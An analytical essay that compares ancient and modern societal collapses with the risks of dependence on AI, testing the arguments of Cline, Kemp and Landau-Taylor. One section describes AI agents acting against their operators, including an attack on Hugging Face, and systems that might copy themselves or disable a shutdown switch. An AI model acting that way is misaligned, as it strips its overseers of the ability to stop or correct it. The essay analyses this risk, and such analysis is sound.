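Analogies can suggest ideas or justify conclusions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains. The idea of testing what happens when two members fail together came from the Bronze Age network model, and it is useful even if the model is wrong about the Hittites. An analogy justifies a conclusion only if the same cause is at work in both cases and no difference between them blocks its effect.

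Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal logic. No general rule tells us which differences between two cases matter, so we have to look at how each mechanism works. Chocolate, for example, can kill a dog because a stimulant in cocoa affects its heart. People have similar hearts, but their bodies break the stimulant down much faster, so we can't infer that chocolate is as dangerous to them.

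| Mechanism | Late Bronze Age | Western Roman Empire | AI-dependent society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Plausible, but the cascade is unproven | Strong: lost provinces meant lost taxes and fewer soldiers | Present, but outages so far have been short |
| Institutional decay | Little evidence | Present, but also in the East, which survived | Individual cases, no measured trend |
| Lost skills | Writing vanished in Greece after the palaces fell | Pottery and building skills vanished in Britain after Roman rule | Some short trials show less learning; evidence on experienced doctors conflicts |
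| Cost of complexity | No measurements | Defence used up reserves, but wealth and geography decided the outcome | Some costs falling, others rising; total unknown |

When Rome lost a province, it also lost income it needed to recover. A failed cloud region does not quickly destroy the income needed to restore it, so modern interdependence is less like Rome's than the shared term suggests. In Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected*, Cline blames the Bronze Age collapse on a network too interdependent to absorb several shocks at once. That would be a closer match, but the history is less certain.

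In the ancient cases, most of the loss of skills came after the state had fallen. It helps explain why recovery took so long, but not why the collapse began. People who depend on AI could lose skills earlier, while everything still works, which would make the first days of a breakdown worse. The modern danger could be greater in this respect, but the ancient cases are not evidence that it is.

### Speed, distance and food

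The Western Roman Empire took about seventy years to break up, while a software fault can cross the world in minutes. Officials have less time to react to a fast failure, but how long the repair takes often matters more. Cloudflare's outage spread almost at once, but engineers had largely repaired it within hours, whereas the Hittites had no way to end a drought that lasted three years. A fast failure is most dangerous when it damages something slow to replace, such as a large power transformer, which can take more than a year to build.

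Ancient societies often recovered with help from outsiders. The Greeks got their alphabet from the Phoenicians. Wismayer reports that Kemp sees today's world as a single interconnected "Global Goliath", and Kemp's publisher, Penguin, warns that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". A global collapse would leave no outsiders to help and nowhere to flee. In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp estimates that Syria's civil war killed about 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million. If every other region had been in the same state, many more people would probably have died.

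But global trade also prevents many local disasters. Suppose ten isolated regions each lose their harvest and go hungry one year in ten, independently of one another. If they shared food and could cope with up to three failed harvests in a year, they would go hungry only about one year in 78, but all ten would go hungry together. Dependence on AI also varies. Chinese companies run their own models, and many rural districts hardly use AI, so a failure of American providers would leave much of the world working unless it also stopped trade or electricity.

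The decline of farming makes a long breakdown much more dangerous. Most Romans were farmers, so they could still grow food when the government failed. More than half of humanity has lived in cities since about 2007. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp estimates that an ice-age hunter-gatherer in Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day, including fuel, while the average European now uses about 230,000. City dwellers could not return to the older level by farming for themselves, because they have no land, tools or seed, and the fields could not feed them all without fertiliser and machinery.

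But this is mainly a reason to fear losing electricity and transport. Farms, power stations and lorries worked without modern AI until recently, and most still could. AI failure starts to threaten the food supply only as operators put AI in control of these systems and remove the staff and manual controls needed to run them without it.

Kemp calls a related idea the "Somalia-Denmark rule": the more a state helps its citizens and the more they rely on it, the worse they fare if it collapses. He cites a review which found that inequality in 28 premodern states averaged more than three-quarters of the possible maximum. Farmers who escaped such a state could gain from its fall, whereas Danes would lose pensions, hospitals and schools. The rule is plausible, but its prediction about Denmark is untested because Denmark has not collapsed. The rule also concerns only how bad a collapse would be.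 A collapse may be less likely where citizens benefit from the state, because they have more reason to defend it.

### Energy, science and records

More energy and knowledge mostly make a society harder to break. Ancient rulers could adapt too. In Big Think's *The real lesson from the first time globalization died*, Cline mentions that the Egyptians tried crossing their cattle with zebu, which tolerate dry conditions better. But these rulers could not sequence a virus or import millions of tonnes of grain. In 2020, companies developed and tested vaccines against a new disease in less than a year.

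The same science has made collapse more dangerous, because a failing state can now leave behind nuclear weapons, whereas a Mycenaean palace could leave only swords and chariots. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium when it fell, according to *Civilisational Collapse Has a Bright Past* (Kemp, 2019).

Modern records exist in many copies, but people can read digital ones only with electricity and working machines. Linear B tablets survived for three thousand years because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay, while most hard drives fail within a couple of decades. These copies therefore help most if the breakdown is short or leaves some places with power and working machines.

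### When the failing part can act

A granary or a tax register did nothing until someone used it. AI agents can act without a person approving each step, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. The closest ancient equivalent is an army, such as the Western Roman government's barbarian soldiers, who made Odoacer king. But Odoacer still needed Italy's farmers and officials, while a capable enough group of AI systems might eventually not need people.

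Because AI systems can act, structural failure can lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Weak institutions make this more likely, because a regulator without experts cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and a government overwhelmed by a crisis may let AI make decisions that its staff can no longer keep up with.

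Dependence also makes people slower to switch a system off. Suppose a system outside human control would do 1,000 units of harm. If switching it off would do 20 units of harm, doing so is worthwhile once the chance that the system is out of control exceeds 2%. If hospitals and payments depend on it and switching it off would do 200 units of harm, its operators have reason to wait until the chance exceeds 20%. By then the system may have copied itself or disabled the switch.

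Loss of control can in turn cause structural failure. AI agents that attacked widely shared software could start a cascade of failures, even if they were only trying to complete a task. A successful response could also do harm, because a company that withdraws a dangerous model simultaneously cuts off every customer who depends on it.

Nobody has yet observed this whole loop, and any of its steps might not happen. But if the loop does occur, thinking structural failure more likely is not automatically a reason to think loss of control less likely. Many of the worst outcomes would involve both, and a society that could manage without its AI systems for a month would be better protected against either.

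### Three better-documented failures

Historians know far more about recent breakdowns than about the collapse of the Hittites. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that they were receiving no warnings. Meanwhile, several power lines sagged into trees and shut down. Shortly after 4 p.m. another important line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread through parts of eight American states and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power.

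Investigators could reconstruct the sequence of failures to the second, so this cascade is proven, unlike the Bronze Age one. Much of the equipment that disconnected was working as designed. Automatic switches cut off lines and generators to protect them from damage, which put more strain on the rest. Neighbouring grids kept running, so engineers could use them to restart the failed ones, and most customers had electricity again within two days. Even so, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

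A society's dependence on infrastructure is a better guide to how much will stop working in a failure than to how people will behave. Kemp's 2019 essay uses the New York blackout of July 1977 to argue that this dependence can lead to chaos. Arson and looting spread, 550 police officers were injured, and police arrested 4,500 looters. But New Yorkers depended on electricity at least as much during the 2003 blackout, when there was little looting. Kemp himself partly blames the city's economic troubles for the violence of 1977, and he writes in *The rewards of ruin* that people usually help one another in disasters.

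The 2008 financial crisis is a closer match for shared AI models. Banks and rating agencies had relied on models that underestimated the risk that house prices would fall across the United States at once. The official US inquiry found that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, a large fund that had lent it money could no longer repay its investors in full. Within days, investors were withdrawing money from similar funds.

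Governments and central banks stopped the run by guaranteeing the funds, rescuing the insurer AIG and lending on a huge scale. No Bronze Age ruler could have supported every palace at once, so the ancient cases provide no evidence of how well such a rescue works. The modern rescue worked because the immediate shortage was of money, which a central bank can create, unlike chips, electricity or experienced engineers. A similar rescue would help AI providers through a financial panic much more than through a physical failure.

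The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 came closest to a collapse in Tainter's sense, although its successor states kept their ministries, schools and railways. Elizabeth Brainerd and David Cutler (2005) found that male life expectancy in Russia fell by more than six years between 1989 and 1994. Estimates of extra deaths during the 1990s range from over one million to more than three million, depending on the death rate researchers assume would otherwise have continued.

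Unlike archaeologists, Brainerd and Cutler could use death records and household surveys to compare explanations. Drinking and stress about the future seemed to matter most, while worsening health care and material hardship explained little. Some of the rise in deaths also followed the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which had probably postponed deaths in the late 1980s. But in the Czech Republic, life expectancy rose after communist rule ended. A political breakdown can therefore kill very large numbers of people without famine or a major war, but the death toll depends heavily on what happens afterward.

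Russians also had alternatives that a more specialised society might lack. By the late 1990s, household plots produced about half the country's farm output. Foreign governments sent food and paid to secure Russia's nuclear weapons, but a global failure would leave no such donors.

### What Cline and Kemp fear now

Cline is certain that our society will collapse or transform itself. He told Big Think that this could happen next week or fifty years from now. He sounded more worried in March 2026. HuffPost's *Eric H. Cline, historiador, sobre el colapso de la civilización* reports that he thought history might be about to repeat itself, that everything seemed to be getting worse faster, and that few people were trying to stop it.

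Cline's prediction has no date, and either collapse or transformation would fulfil it, so it can hardly be wrong. His examples are easier to test. He treats the worldwide delays after a ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021 as a warning, but they also show that the trading network could absorb the loss of a major route for about a week. His comparison of tin with today's lithium and chips holds in part, because few places supply any of them. But nobody can turn a worn-out AI chip into a new one the way a smith could melt down and recast a bronze tool.

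Cline also suspects that the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic might have brought down the global economy if they had struck together. That is possible, because governments would have had to support banks and closed businesses at the same time. The gap between the crises also gave policymakers time to learn, and in 2020 the US Federal Reserve revived several emergency lending programmes it had created in 2008. This supports his general point about simultaneous shocks but doesn't show how close the world came to disaster. He mentions AI only in passing, saying that it might cause the collapse and adding, "But who knows?"

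Kemp calls AI "an accelerant" of arms races, surveillance and economic exploitation in the notes to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*. The notes add that AI need not resemble Skynet, the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films, to be dangerous. Wismayer reports that Kemp considers self-inflicted collapse the most likely future for global society. Kemp also describes a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

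The claim that AI accelerates existing dangers is plausible and fits the competitive pressure already on companies and states. But the Silicon Goliath, like gradual disempowerment, would be the opposite of a collapse, because the state would survive while its people lost power. Kemp bases his forecast of collapse largely on signs such as growing inequality and oligarchy, which he says preceded almost every past case. He would also need to count the societies where inequality grew without a collapse following.

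### Have people predicted this too often?

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 article in Palladium, argues that warnings of collapse have a poor record. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Later warnings concerned radioactive fallout, nuclear winter (a long cold period caused by smoke from burning cities), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI.

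Landau-Taylor sees a common pattern in predictions of catastrophe. Thinkers identify an extreme case that would be fatal, and some of them then vividly describe it happening soon. Activists and journalists drop the qualifications, and after twenty or thirty years people lose interest. He accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that each prediction needs judging on its merits, but he objects to the leap from "possible" to "soon". Cline makes a similar leap from claiming that every society eventually falls or changes to claiming that history is about to repeat itself.

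Mascareño argues in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (2024) that stories about climate change and AI often follow an old religious pattern, in which catastrophe is inevitable unless people act now. This may explain why such warnings spread, but a warning that follows the pattern can still be correct. Kemp recognises the problem and cites extinction fears from the 1920s as a reason to look for a reliable way to put today's threats into perspective.

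Some of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list are also weak evidence that such forecasts fail. The prediction of nuclear winter is untested because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Pollution fell partly because governments responded to warnings by making factories install cleaner equipment. Baldwin correctly predicted that cities would be bombed, though civilisation did not end as he expected. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, and around 40% in the worst-hit regions. Someone can worry about structural failure without expecting anything worse than that.

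A clean record is also limited evidence against extinction, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. Collapse would leave survivors to write about it, so the failed predictions are some evidence against it. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates its chance of happening in the next one as 1/(*n* + 2). If all seven predictions before AI count as failed trials, the estimate for the eighth is one in nine.

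That number is not a forecast for AI. Laplace's rule starts from the assumption that every possible probability is equally likely, which makes most predicted disasters look far too likely, and the seven threats were too different to count as repeated trials of the same event. But seven failed predictions are too few to rule out that an eighth will come true. They are a good reason to ask anyone who predicts an AI-driven collapse which service would fail, what else would stop, and why people could not repair it in time.
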